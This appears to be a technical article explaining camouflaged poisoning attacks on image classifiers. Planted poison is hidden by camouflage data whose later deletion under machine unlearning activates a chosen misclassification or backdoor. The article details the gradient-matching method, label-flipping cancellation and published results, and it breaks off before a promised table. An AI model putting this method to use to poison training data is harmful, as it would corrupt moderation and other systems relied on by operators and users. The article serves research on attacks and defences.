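# Camouflaged poisoning attacks: planted training data that causes harm when part of it is deleted

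## What a camouflaged poisoning attack is

A camouflaged poisoning attack plants training data that harms a machine-learning model only after part of that data is deleted. The attacker plants two sets of examples. The poison set, on its own, would cause the trained model to make an error the attacker has chosen. The camouflage set cancels that effect while it stays in the training data. Later the attacker asks the model's operator to delete the camouflage set, the operator updates the model as if those examples had never existed, and the error appears. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced and named the attack.

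They illustrate the attack with a social media platform that uses a model to sort uploaded images into "safe" and "unsafe". An attacker wants a particular image, such as a sexually inappropriate picture of a politician, to pass as safe and start circulating just before an election. Some time before the election, the attacker gets some slightly altered images into the filter's training data. The trained filter correctly blocks the politician's picture. When the election is near, the attacker asks the platform to delete some of the altered images. The platform complies, as privacy law may well require, and retrains the filter on the remaining data. The new filter lets the picture through.

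The scenario is hypothetical. Di and colleagues ran their experiments on standard image-recognition datasets, where the error might be mistaking a deer for a bird, and they did not attack a working moderation system. Still, the scenario shows something odd about the attack. The platform carries out the deletion correctly, by the most thorough method there is, and doing so lets the picture through.

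### Poisoning, targets and triggers

The models in these experiments are classifiers, which learn from examples that each pair an input with a label, such as a photograph of a deer with the label "deer". Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels, and the operator then measures accuracy on images the model wasn't trained on. Many operators gather examples from the public or their own users, so an outsider can often contribute a few.

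This makes data poisoning possible. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly, as any adversarial attack during the training stage, and classifies its forms by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning degrades the model on more or less all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a small number of chosen inputs, often just one. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to assign a label chosen by the attacker to any input that carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. In BadNets (2017), the first backdoor attack of this kind, the trigger was a small patch on the image.

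Targeted poisoning suits an attacker who needs only one input misclassified, such as someone who wants the politician's picture to pass, and it does not require changing that input. A backdoor works on any number of inputs, but the attacker must add the trigger to each one. Di and colleagues camouflaged targeted poisoning, and Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025) camouflaged backdoors in *ReVeil*. Their triggers included a black-and-white checkerboard of three by three pixels in the corner of the image.

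Planted examples can also differ in how suspicious they look. Clean-label examples have labels that look correct to a human inspector. For example, an attacker might slightly alter the pixels of a bird photograph and keep the label "bird". Di and colleagues change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so that a person would give the altered image the same label as the original. They concede that "looks correct" is a subjective standard. NIST instead defines clean-label attacks by what the attacker controls, which is the examples but not the labels. The two definitions mostly agree, but a correctly labelled photograph with a visible patch in the corner would meet NIST's definition and might still look suspicious to an inspector.

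### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Deleting a file from a database does not do this, because the model's parameters still reflect what it learned from the file. The obvious solution is to train a new model from scratch on the remaining data. Researchers treat the result as the reference for unlearning, but retraining takes a lot of computation.

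Researchers have looked for unlearning methods that take less computation than full retraining. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), divides these methods into two families. Exact unlearning still retrains without the deleted examples but limits how much of the data it reprocesses. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's parameters to get close to what retraining would have produced, usually with some trade-off between speed and fidelity.

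The best-known exact unlearning method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), from Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), *Machine Unlearning*. It splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model independently on each, and combines the models' answers to each new input. Each example is in exactly one shard, so deleting it requires retraining only that shard's model.

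All these unlearning methods are meant to produce the model that training on the remaining data would give, which is also the model the attacker wants. Di and colleagues therefore argue that the attack should work against any unlearning procedure that imitates retraining well enough. The reasoning is sound for exact methods that retrain on all the remaining data. For approximate methods, it depends on how closely they imitate retraining, which has to be tested experimentally.

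### The protocol

Di and colleagues describe the attack as an exchange between an attacker and a victim. The clean training data is $S_{cl}$, the poison set is $S_{po}$, and the camouflage set is $S_{ca}$.

1. The attacker adds both planted sets to the clean data, which gives $S_{cpc} = S_{cl} + S_{po} + S_{ca}$.
2. The victim trains a model on $S_{cpc}$. Call its parameters $\theta_{cpc}$.
3. The attacker asks the victim to delete $S_{ca}$.
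4. The victim retrains from scratch on what remains, $S_{cp} = S_{cl} + S_{po}$, and gets a new model, $\theta_{cp}$.

The subscripts are initials for clean, poison and camouflage, and the last *c* disappears when the victim deletes the camouflage. The attack is in its dormant phase between training and deletion, and it activates in step 4, when the victim acts on the deletion request. A third model, $\theta_{cl}$, is what training on the clean data alone would have produced. The victim never trains it, but it is the baseline for the dormant phase, during which $\theta_{cpc}$ should behave much as $\theta_{cl}$ would have.

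The attacker prepares the poison first, then designs the camouflage to pull training back towards the right answer. Both sets have to be small relative to the clean data, partly to escape notice and partly because a single contributor rarely controls much of a dataset. Di and colleagues give the sizes as percentages of the clean data, $b_p$ for the poison and $b_c$ for the camouflage. These range from 0.2% to 2% in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, where 1% is about 500 images.

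These four steps do not require the error to be targeted. Alam and colleagues describe the backdoor version with a service provider that collects data from its users, trains a model, evaluates it, checks it for signs of poisoning and deploys it only if it passes. The deletion request comes after deployment. The attacker then puts the trigger on real inputs, an extra stage that the targeted attack lacks because its target needs no alteration.

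The attacker may not need to delete the whole camouflage set either. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the deletion request as covering any subset of it, and in the paper's main tests on CIFAR-10 the attacker asks to delete 250 images. Some camouflage then remains in the training data, so the updated model is not strictly $\theta_{cp}$.

The same scheme has other names in the literature. Liu and colleagues classify it under "preconditioned unlearning attacks" and call the camouflage mitigation data. Alam and colleagues write about concealed backdoors, and Zhao and colleagues write about unlearning-activated backdoors.

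### When the attack has succeeded

Success depends on two models and not just on the last one. In the targeted case, write $f(x, \theta)$ for the label that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to an input $x$. The attacker needs

$$f(x_{target}, \theta_{cpc}) = y_{target} \quad \text{and} \quad f(x_{target}, \theta_{cp}) = y_{adversarial},$$

where $y_{target}$ is the correct label of the chosen input and $y_{adversarial}$ the wrong one that the attacker prefers. Both models must also have comparable accuracy on everything else. Zhao and colleagues write down matching conditions for a backdoor, with a triggered input in place of the single target.

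| Input | Model before deletion | Model after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen target, or an input with the trigger | correct label | attacker's label |
| Any ordinary input | correct label | correct label |

No real model satisfies the table exactly, since even an unpoisoned one makes mistakes. For backdoors, researchers therefore report two rates, each measured before and after deletion. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's label, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Zhao and colleagues' definition requires a low ASR before deletion, then a high ASR and "acceptable" benign accuracy afterwards, but it sets no thresholds, so readers have to judge whether an attack with an ASR of 15% before deletion counts as dormant.

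It is tempting to look only at the error after deletion, since that is the part that does damage. But a high figure there is compatible with a complete failure of the camouflage. Zhao and colleagues compared their own method with Sleeper Agent, an earlier backdoor attack to which they added a simple camouflage of random noise. On CIFAR-10, with SISA carrying out the deletion, Sleeper Agent ended with an ASR of 99.40%, against 89.01% for their own method. On that figure alone it wins. Before deletion, however, Sleeper Agent's ASR was already 37.63%, while theirs was 8.91%. More than a third of triggered inputs were going to the attacker's label while the backdoor should have been asleep, which Zhao and colleagues call premature exposure. (The comparison is no verdict on Sleeper Agent as such. Its designers never meant it to lie dormant, and the noise camouflage was Zhao and colleagues' own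 improvisation.)

Camouflage can also fail when the attack has a single target. Di and colleagues count poisoning as successful when $\theta_{cp}$ makes the chosen error. Among the runs where poisoning succeeded, they count camouflaging as successful when $\theta_{cpc}$ classifies the target correctly. In one set of five runs on CIFAR-10, they planted 2% poison and 1% camouflage, with the looser limit of 16 on pixel changes. Poisoning succeeded in all five runs, but camouflaging succeeded in only one. In the other four, the model misclassified the target before any deletion, so the attack was ordinary poisoning with useless extra images. With 1% poison and 1% camouflage, camouflaging succeeded in four runs out of five.

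The second percentage is conditional on the first, so the success rate of the whole attack is the product of the two. For ResNet-50, one of the larger networks they tried, Di and colleagues report 80% for poisoning and 25% for camouflaging, so the whole attack again worked in one in five runs. These rates are rough because there were so few runs.

The condition on ordinary accuracy is easy to meet when the planted sets are small. In the runs with 2% poison and 1% camouflage, accuracy was 82.13% for the clean model, 82.19% with both planted sets and 82.31% with the poison alone, differences too small to be meaningful. The condition is harder to meet when the attacker needs a larger share of the data. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images each, Di and colleagues altered about 13% of the training set, and accuracy changed by as much as 7%. A change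 that large might lead an operator to inspect the new model more closely, regardless of how it classifies the target.

### What the attacker gains over ordinary poisoning

Ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the operator trains and deploys the model, and the attacker has little control over when that happens. With camouflage, the attacker chooses when to activate the attack by filing a deletion request. Di and colleagues think this makes the attack potentially more dangerous than ordinary poisoning. In their election scenario it clearly does, because a picture that gets past the filter a year early may do little harm and may also lead the platform to fix the filter. However, the attacker's control over timing depends on how soon the operator acts on requests. If a platform collected deletion requests and retrained every few months, the attack would activate on the platform's schedule.

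Camouflage also helps the attacker because the operator finds nothing wrong when first inspecting the model. The size of this benefit depends on the kind of attack. A single misclassified image is hard to notice in ordinary testing even without camouflage, because one more error on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. In this case, camouflage mainly protects against someone testing the exact image the attacker targeted, which is unlikely for a random deer but quite possible for a well-known politician.

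The gain is larger for backdoors. Defenders have tools that probe a trained model for signs of a trigger, and Zhao and colleagues point out that an ordinary backdoor is usually active as soon as training ends. Less visible triggers and correct labels have made the planted images harder to spot, but they don't hide the finished model's behaviour. A dormant backdoor shows much less of that behaviour during the provider's checks.

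Camouflage uses up part of the limited number of images an attacker can plant. Di and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this by splitting a budget of 2% in two ways, over six runs each. When the whole budget went to poison, the target was misclassified in five of the six runs (83%). When half went to poison and half to camouflage, the poison again worked in five runs, and the camouflage then worked in four of those five (80%), so the full attack succeeded in four runs out of six. In this small sample, the poison was just as effective with half as many images, and the camouflaged attack succeeded less often only because the camouflage could also fail.

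### Neighbouring attacks with other aims

Attackers can exploit deletion requests in other ways, and these attacks are easy to confuse with camouflaged poisoning. The closest relative is the slow-down attack in *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022), which Di and colleagues name as the motivation for their own work. It targets certified removal, a method that handles most deletion requests with a fast approximate update, keeps a running bound on the accumulated error, and retrains the model from scratch once the bound passes a fixed threshold. Retraining takes about a thousand times as long as an update. The attacker contributes data designed to raise the bound as much as possible when removed, then requests its removal, so the operator has to retrain far more often than planned. Marchant and colleagues liken this to a denial-of-service attack.

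Both attackers plant data and then ask the operator to delete some of it. In the slow-down attack, erasing the planted data takes a lot of computation but leaves a model as good as if the data had never been there. In camouflaged poisoning, the harm comes from the poison set, which stays in the training data when the attacker has other planted data deleted.

Other deletion requests aim to make the model worse in general. Liu and colleagues describe "over-unlearning", in which a user submits specially altered data for deletion so that the update removes more than it should and overall accuracy drops. They also describe a usability attack, in which the attacker contributes training data whose later removal degrades the whole model. Neither attack aims for an error chosen in advance, and both lower overall accuracy, the figure that operators watch most closely. NIST notes that standard performance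 metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, and they would probably reveal these attacks too.

An attack's aim does not always identify its type. Liu and colleagues also report attacks in which crafted deletion requests cause a specific misclassification without any planted data. The data in these requests was never in the training set, so an operator can catch them by checking each request against its records. A request to delete camouflage passes that check because the images are in the training data and the person asking supplied them.

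## How added training data can cancel other added data

The usual remedy for poisoned training data is to find and remove it. In a camouflaged attack, the attacker must instead leave the poison in and neutralise it by adding more examples. Di and colleagues consider it an interesting question in its own right whether adding points alone can nullify a poisoning attack.

Adding ordinary clean data weakens poison, but slowly. *Nightshade* (2023), which describes a poisoning attack on text-to-image models, reports that the amount of poison an attacker needs grows linearly with the amount of clean data on the same concept. A model poisoned with 500 images still showed an attack success rate of 84% after training on 200,000 more clean images. These figures come from image generators and may not carry over to classifiers. But an attacker who controls 1% of a dataset can't rely on dilution and has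 to design the camouflage to counter the particular poison.

### An exact cancellation

A loss function measures how badly the model's output fits each example's label, and training lowers the total loss over all examples. It usually does this in small steps, each guided by the gradient, which is the slope of the total loss with respect to each parameter. If the losses of two examples add up to the same constant whatever the parameter values, the pair contributes nothing to the gradient.

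Di and colleagues give a case where this happens exactly. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and the model gives each input a score $f(x, \theta)$ whose sign is the predicted label. Let the loss be linear, $-y f(x, \theta)$. For every poison example $(x, y)$, the attacker adds the same image with the opposite label, $(x, -y)$. The two losses then sum to

$$-y f(x,\theta) + y f(x,\theta) = 0$$

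for every value of $\theta$. The total loss on $S_{cpc}$ therefore equals the total loss on $S_{cl}$, and so do all its gradients and higher derivatives. Training proceeds as it would on the clean data, however cleverly the attacker designed the poison. Once the victim deletes the flipped copies, the poison's terms return in full.

The argument applies to any model, including a neural network, because it doesn't depend on the internal structure of $f$. It does require the poison and its copy to affect the model at the same time. When a network is trained in small batches, the two usually fall in different batches and the parameters change in between, so the cancellation is slightly inexact.

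For a simple linear model it is possible to write down the result of training. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, studied the same loss with a constant added, under the name "unhinged loss". With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, the best weights are

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i,$$

an average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A poison adds $yx$ to the sum and its flipped copy adds $-yx$. Only $N$ changes. With 50,000 clean images, 100 poisons and 100 copies, $N$ rises to 50,200 and the weights shrink by 0.4%. Every score keeps its sign, so the model classifies every possible image as the clean model would.

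### Hinge and logistic losses

For flipped copies to cancel exactly under some other loss, the losses for the two labels have to add up to a constant at every score $z$:

$$\ell(z, +1) + \ell(z, -1) = \text{constant}.$$

Researchers know this condition from work on label noise, which aims to learn the right classifier even though annotators have mislabelled some of the data by accident. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, up to scaling and shifting, the linear loss is the only convex loss that meets it. Convex losses have curves that never bend downwards, which makes them easier to minimise. If two convex losses sum to a constant, each equals that constant minus the other, so its curve never bends upwards either and must be a straight line.

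Some non-convex losses also meet the condition. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) lists the sigmoid loss and the zero-one loss, which counts errors. Di and colleagues' claim that label flipping works only with linear loss is therefore slightly too strict. This makes little practical difference, because the standard losses for two-class problems are convex but not linear.

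Two of these are the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yz)$, and the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$. The table shows the total loss of a poison and its flipped copy at several scores, with the net slope in brackets. A positive slope means training pushes the score down.

| Score $z$ | Linear pair | Hinge pair | Logistic pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0) | 2 (0) | 1.39 (0) |
| 0.5 | 0 (0) | 2 (0) | 1.45 (0.24) |
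| 2 | 0 (0) | 3 (1) | 2.25 (0.76) |
| 4 | 0 (0) | 5 (1) | 4.04 (0.96) |

The hinge pair sums to 2 whenever the score $z$ is between −1 and 1, so the copies cancel exactly in that range. Outside it, the sum is $1 + |z|$, and the pair pulls the score back towards the range with the full gradient of one copy. The logistic pair's sum has no flat range. It is lowest at $z = 0$, where the model gives both labels equal probability, and the pair pulls every other score towards 0.

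This happens because both losses are steeper for an example the model gets wrong. Take a poison labelled +1 whose score is 2. The model already fits it well, so under logistic loss the poison pushes the score up with a slope of only 0.12. The model gets the copy labelled −1 badly wrong, so the copy pushes the score down with a slope of 0.88. The difference between the two slopes is the 0.76 in the table.

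Whether this leftover pull hurts the attacker depends on its direction. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a target as +1 when its correct label is −1, and the poison images are labelled +1. If the model scores a poison at 2, the leftover pull is downwards, towards the target's correct label, so the camouflage overcorrects. That may be fine during the dormant phase. If the model scores the poison at −2, the leftover pull is upwards and helps the poison. Under hinge loss, the flipped copy then exerts no pull because the model already fits it, so the poison acts as if it had no camouflage.

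### How complete does the cancellation have to be?

"Cancelling the poison" can mean three things. In the strictest sense, the model ends up with the same parameters as the clean model, $\theta_{cpc} = \theta_{cl}$. In a weaker sense, the two models give the same label to every input. In the weakest sense, they give the same label to the attacked input but may differ on others. Each sense implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. For example, the linear model with slightly shrunken weights behaves exactly like the clean one but has different parameters.

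It can be difficult to make the camouflaged model's parameters match those of a model trained only on clean data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when an attacker can steer training to chosen parameters by adding data. They test whether the gradients of the old and new data sum to zero at those parameters. They studied attacks that lower overall accuracy, but the test also applies to camouflage if the old data is $S_{cl} + S_{po}$ and the chosen parameters are $\theta_{cl}$.

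For least-squares regression they find that any share of added data is enough in principle, as long as the attacker can choose the points freely. Logistic regression has a minimum. Let $t = yz$ be an example's score counted as positive when it agrees with the label. When logistic regression without a penalty has finished training, the values of

$$\frac{t}{1 + e^{t}}$$

add up to zero over the training data. They already do so for the clean data at $\theta_{cl}$, which means that the poison and camouflage values have to cancel each other. No camouflage example can supply more than about 0.28. A poison that the clean model scores at 2 on the wrong side of its label contributes −1.76, so restoring the clean parameters takes more than six camouflage examples for each such poison. A flipped copy supplies 0.24, far too little. On the other hand, if the clean model already agrees with the labels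 of all the poison images, this calculation sets no minimum.

An attacker rarely needs cancellation this exact. Di and colleagues describe their aim as a model that "behaves identical" to the clean one, but their optimised camouflage is designed only to lower the loss on the target with its correct label. Their experiments check the label the model gives the target, which is the same-answer requirement, and the model's accuracy on ordinary images. Alam and colleagues camouflage backdoors with correctly labelled images that carry the trigger. They write that the link between trigger and label remains in the model and is only suppressed, so they don't claim same parameters either.

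Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models behave the same way. On a two-class problem, two models that each classify 82% of images correctly could disagree on as many as 36% of them. Models trained on nearly the same data usually differ far less, but equal accuracy can't rule out smaller differences, including ones near the target.

### The test on a linear classifier

Di and colleagues tried label flipping on a linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes a weighted sum of an image's pixel values and classifies the image by the sign of that sum. They turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class problem by merging the birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs and horses into "animal" and the planes, cars, ships and trucks into "machine", and they report training with hinge loss. The poison was 100 images, or 0.2% of the clean data. They compared two kinds of camouflage: copies with flipped labels,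 and correctly labelled images altered by gradient matching so that training on them pushes the target back to its correct label.

Each setting had ten runs. As before, the camouflaging rate covers only the runs in which the poison worked, so the last column gives the number of runs in which the whole attack succeeded.

| Camouflage | Limit on pixel changes | Poisoning | Camouflaging | Whole attack |
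|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped copies (0.2%) | 8 | 70% | 71.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Flipped copies (0.2%) | 16 | 100% | 40% | 4 of 10 |
| Gradient matching (0.4%) | 8 | 70% | 100% | 7 of 10 |
| Gradient matching (0.4%) | 16 | 100% | 70% | 7 of 10 |

Looser limits on the pixel changes made the poison more reliable but the camouflage less reliable. For flipped copies, the camouflaging rate fell from 71.5% of seven runs to 40% of ten runs, so the whole attack succeeded in only one fewer run. Gradient matching did better at both limits, but it also used twice as many camouflage images, so the table doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from the method.

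Average accuracy barely changed. The clean model classified 81.63% of test images correctly, and the averages for the other models were all between 81.60% and 81.74%.

If the flipped copies had cancelled the poison exactly, the camouflaged model would have been the same as the clean model, and camouflaging would have succeeded whenever the clean model classified the target correctly. But it failed in two of seven runs and then in six of ten. For hinge loss to behave like linear loss here, the model's scores must stay between −1 and 1. Di and colleagues justify the experiment by noting that the two losses are similar "when the domain is bounded", but limiting the size of the images does not by itself keep the scores in that range.

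Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that an SVM with hinge loss has the same solution as one with linear loss if the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R^2$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input vector. A penalty that strong keeps the weights so small that every score stays in the range where hinge loss is linear. Di and colleagues scaled every image to length 1, so they would have needed $\lambda \geq 1$. They trained the SVM with scikit-learn's *LinearSVC*, whose default penalty would correspond to a $\lambda$ of about 0.00002 on 50,000 images. If they kept anything close to the default, many scores could have left the linear range.

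With a larger pixel limit, the attacker can also make poison images look more like the target to the classifier. More of them might then have scores beyond −1 on the wrong side of their labels, where flipped copies are useless. This could explain the drop to 40%, but it is a guess because the published results give only success rates and accuracies, not scores.

Scikit-learn's routine uses the squared hinge loss by default. Under that loss, the combined loss of a flipped pair has no flat range, so the pair pulls every score towards zero. Di and colleagues specify the plain hinge, so this matters only if they left the default in place. For convenience, they also altered existing images instead of adding new ones, and expected no qualitative difference. Even a perfect cancellation would then leave the model without the clean originals of the poison images. With 100 images out of 50,000, the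 effect is probably small, though a target close to the boundary between the classes might still cross it.

### Why an attacker needs something better

Flipped copies are easy to catch. The poison in these experiments is clean-label, so its flipped copies must carry false labels, such as "machine" on a photograph of a frog, and anyone who looks at the image will notice. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, points out that label flipping leaves no strange artefacts in the images themselves, but it also lists several defences against it. The same image appears in the data under both labels, so a program can find and remove the duplicates without human inspection.

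However, the effect of cleaning the data depends on which images the operator removes. Removing every image that appears under both labels takes out the poison along with the camouflage and ends the attack. If the operator removes only the images with false labels before training, the camouflage is gone but the correctly labelled poison remains, so the first model is poisoned. The attacker loses control over the timing but may still cause the intended error.

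The method also doesn't extend well beyond two classes, because with ten classes, for example, a label has no single opposite. The attacker could add a copy of the poison under the target's correct label, but with cross-entropy, the usual loss for such problems, the poison and this copy together push the model towards splitting its confidence evenly between the two classes. Adding nine copies, one under each of the other labels, is closer to label flipping. These copies cancel the poison exactly if the losses for all ten labels add up to a constant. Of three common losses compared in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), mean absolute error has this property, but squared error and cross-entropy do not.

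*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) shows that any loss for several classes splits, uniquely up to constants, into a part that cancels when summed over all the labels and a part that does not depend on the label. Ten copies of an image, each with a different one of the ten labels, therefore cancel the first part and leave ten times the second. For cross-entropy, this remainder is smallest when the network gives all the classes the same score. If a network gives 90% confidence to the class a poison image is labeled with, the poison alone pushes that class's score up with a slope of 0.1, while the ten copies together push it down with a slope of 8.

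Lemire Paquin and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, only one convex multi-class loss allows exact cancellation, and it is again linear in the scores. The attacker has to work with whatever loss the victim chooses. Exact cancellation would also take a lot of data. On CIFAR-10, 500 poison images would need 4,500 falsely labelled copies, or 9% of the training set. Di and colleagues, who trained their neural networks with cross-entropy, therefore used correctly labelled camouflage designed to correct the model's answer on the target, rather than trying to cancel each poison image.

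## Targeted misclassification by gradient matching

For neural networks, Di and colleagues make both planted sets by slightly altering the pixels of correctly labelled images. It is hard to find changes that will have the desired effect on a network that has not been trained yet.

### A problem with two levels

Write $\ell(x, y; \theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ with label $y$, and $\Delta_i$ for the pixel changes to image $i$. To make the poison set, the attacker wants to solve

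$$\min_{\Delta} \; \ell(x_{target}, y_{adversarial}; \theta(\Delta)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, in which the victim looks for parameters with a low average loss over all $N$ images. The left-hand part is the attacker's aim, a trained model with a low loss on the target under the wrong label. The attacker may change only the poison images, and may change each pixel only up to the limit.

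This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation depends on the result of another. The pixel changes affect the target only through the trained parameters, so the attacker would have to retrain the network to find out whether a change helps. Directly computing the best way to change the pixels is no easier, because the calculation has to run backwards through every step of training. Di and colleagues train for 20,000 steps (40 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 100).

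MetaPoison, an attack that Huang and colleagues published in 2020, simulates only a couple of training steps ahead and averages over 24 models at different stages of training. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that it still needs about 8,900 passes over the training data to attack one image, equivalent to more than 220 complete training runs of 40 passes each. For ImageNet, which has over a million images, they estimate that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on one graphics processor, compared with less than four hours for their own method, gradient matching.

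### Matching the gradient

If an attacker added the target, such as a photograph of a deer, to the training data with the label "bird", training would lower the loss on that example along with the others, and the model would probably learn the error. But an inspector would easily spot the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues instead take correctly labelled photographs of birds and alter the pixels until the photographs' combined gradient resembles the gradient of the deer labelled "bird". Training on these photographs then pushes the model's parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabelled deer would.

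Ideally the two gradients would match at every value of $\theta$ that training passes through. No set of small pixel changes can achieve this, so Geiping and colleagues match them at a single model, $\theta_{cl}$, which the attacker trains on clean data. With $P$ poison images, the two gradients are

$$g_{adv} = \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x_{target}, y_{adversarial}; \theta_{cl}), \qquad g_{po}(\Delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i; \theta_{cl}),$$

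and the attacker minimises the cosine loss

$$\phi(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{adv}, \, g_{po}(\Delta) \rangle}{\lVert g_{adv} \rVert \, \lVert g_{po}(\Delta) \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The loss is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The loss ignores the gradients' lengths because these vary enormously during training. When Geiping and colleagues used the squared distance between the gradients instead, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%, although the squared distance did better on very narrow networks.

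The attacker starts from random pixel changes, computes $\phi$, adjusts the pixels to lower it and trims any change that exceeds the limit. After 250 of these steps, the attacker can start again from other random changes and keep the set with the lowest $\phi$. The method is fast because the network's parameters stay fixed throughout and the calculation doesn't involve the clean images.

A match at one $\theta$ may not affect a victim who starts training from different random parameters. Geiping and colleagues prove that each training step also lowers the target's loss under the wrong label if the steps are small enough and the full training gradient stays at an angle of clearly less than 90 degrees to $g_{adv}$. But the proof assumes this alignment continues, while the attacker has arranged it at only one point, and it doesn't guarantee that the loss falls far enough to change the label.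 Their measurements on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, are better evidence. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training when the data contained poison, but without poison it started positive and then turned negative, so further training worked against the misclassification.

### Turning the method round

Camouflage uses the same calculation with different ingredients. In one of Di and colleagues' test cases, the target is a deer that the attacker wants the model to call a bird:

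| | Poison set | Camouflage set |
|---|---|---|
| Images the attacker alters | birds labelled "bird" | deer labelled "deer" |
| Gradient they imitate | the target labelled "bird" | the target labelled "deer" |
| Model used for the match | $\theta_{cl}$, trained on clean data | $\theta_{cp}$, trained on clean data and poison |

With $C$ camouflage images, the loss is

$$\psi(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{true}, \, g_{ca}(\Delta) \rangle}{\lVert g_{true} \rVert \, \lVert g_{ca}(\Delta) \rVert},$$

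where $g_{true}$ is the gradient of the target with its correct label and $g_{ca}(\Delta)$ is the sum of the camouflage images' gradients, both at $\theta_{cp}$.

The attacker therefore has to make the poison first, train a model on it, and then make the camouflage. The attacker makes the camouflage using $\theta_{cp}$, which approximates the model the victim will have only at the end of the attack.

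The reason for this order is how cross-entropy behaves. A training step on the target raises the score of the labelled class and lowers each other class's score in proportion to the probability the model gives that class. Suppose the clean model gives the target 98% for "deer" and most of the remaining 2% for "horse". The correct-label gradient is then very small, and it mainly raises "deer" and lowers "horse". Because the cosine loss ignores the gradient's length and matches only its direction, camouflage computed on the clean model would mainly guard against misclassification as "horse". The poisoned model gives most of the probability to "bird", so there the correct-label gradient mainly raises "deer" and lowers "bird", which is what the attacker needs during the dormant phase. This argument is theoretical. Di and colleagues report no comparison with camouflage made on the clean model,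 so it is unknown how much this order improves the attack's success rate.

### Six networks on CIFAR-10

Di and colleagues tried the attack on six networks, with 0.6% poison and 0.6% camouflage (300 images each) and a pixel limit of 16. They ran every network with the same five random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and here it also determines the target, the wrong label and the images to alter. In every run, the victim deleted the camouflage by retraining from scratch.

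| Network | Poisoning | Camouflaging | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 100% | 80% | 80% (4 of 5) |
| VGG-16 | 80% | 75% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 75% | 60% (3 of 5) |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 50% | 40% (2 of 5) |
| ResNet-50 | 80% | 25% | 20% (1 of 5) |
| MobileNetV2 | 60% | 33% | 20% (1 of 5) |

The last column is again the product of the other two. In total, the poison worked in 24 of 30 runs and the camouflage in 14 of those 24, so hiding the error was harder than causing it. Gradient-matched camouflage did better on the linear classifier, where the whole attack succeeded in seven of ten runs. Di and colleagues write that camouflaging worked at least 70% of the time on ResNet-34, but their detailed results give 50%.

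They also say that accuracy changed minimally, which is true of four of the networks but not of ResNet-50 or MobileNetV2. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 81.02% when trained on clean data, 84.62% with both planted sets and 81.76% after deletion. MobileNetV2 went from 82.79% to 85.47%, then fell to 83.26%. Slightly altering 1.2% of the images should not make a network better at classifying ordinary ones, so something else probably differed between the runs. An operator who lost almost three points of accuracy by deleting 300 images would have a reason to investigate. The camouflage also worked least often on these two networks.

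### Larger images, smaller datasets

Imagenette and Imagewoof contain larger photographs than CIFAR-10 but far fewer of them. Imagenette's classes, such as parachutes and petrol pumps, are easy to tell apart, while Imagewoof's ten classes are all dog breeds.

| Dataset and network | Size of each planted set | Poisoning | Camouflaging | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, VGG-16 | 6.3% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
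| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 6.3% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Imagewoof, ResNet-18 | 6.6% | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |

Di and colleagues report using five seeds, but five runs can't produce a rate of 25% or 50%, so at least two of these rows must come from a different number of runs.

In these runs, altering about 13% of the data came with accuracy changes of up to 7%. The percentages look much larger than on CIFAR-10 partly because the datasets are small. The poison and camouflage sets have about 600 images each, only twice as many as before. But all the poison images come from one class and all the camouflage images from another, and each Imagenette class has only about 950 images, so the attacker has altered nearly two thirds of the images in both classes. The comparable share on CIFAR-10 was 6%. An outsider who contributes a few images to a public collection could conceivably alter 6% of a class, but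 hardly two thirds.

### How much camouflage the poison needs

Di and colleagues varied the sizes of the two sets on ResNet-18, with six runs per setting. Converted from their percentages into numbers of runs, the results are:

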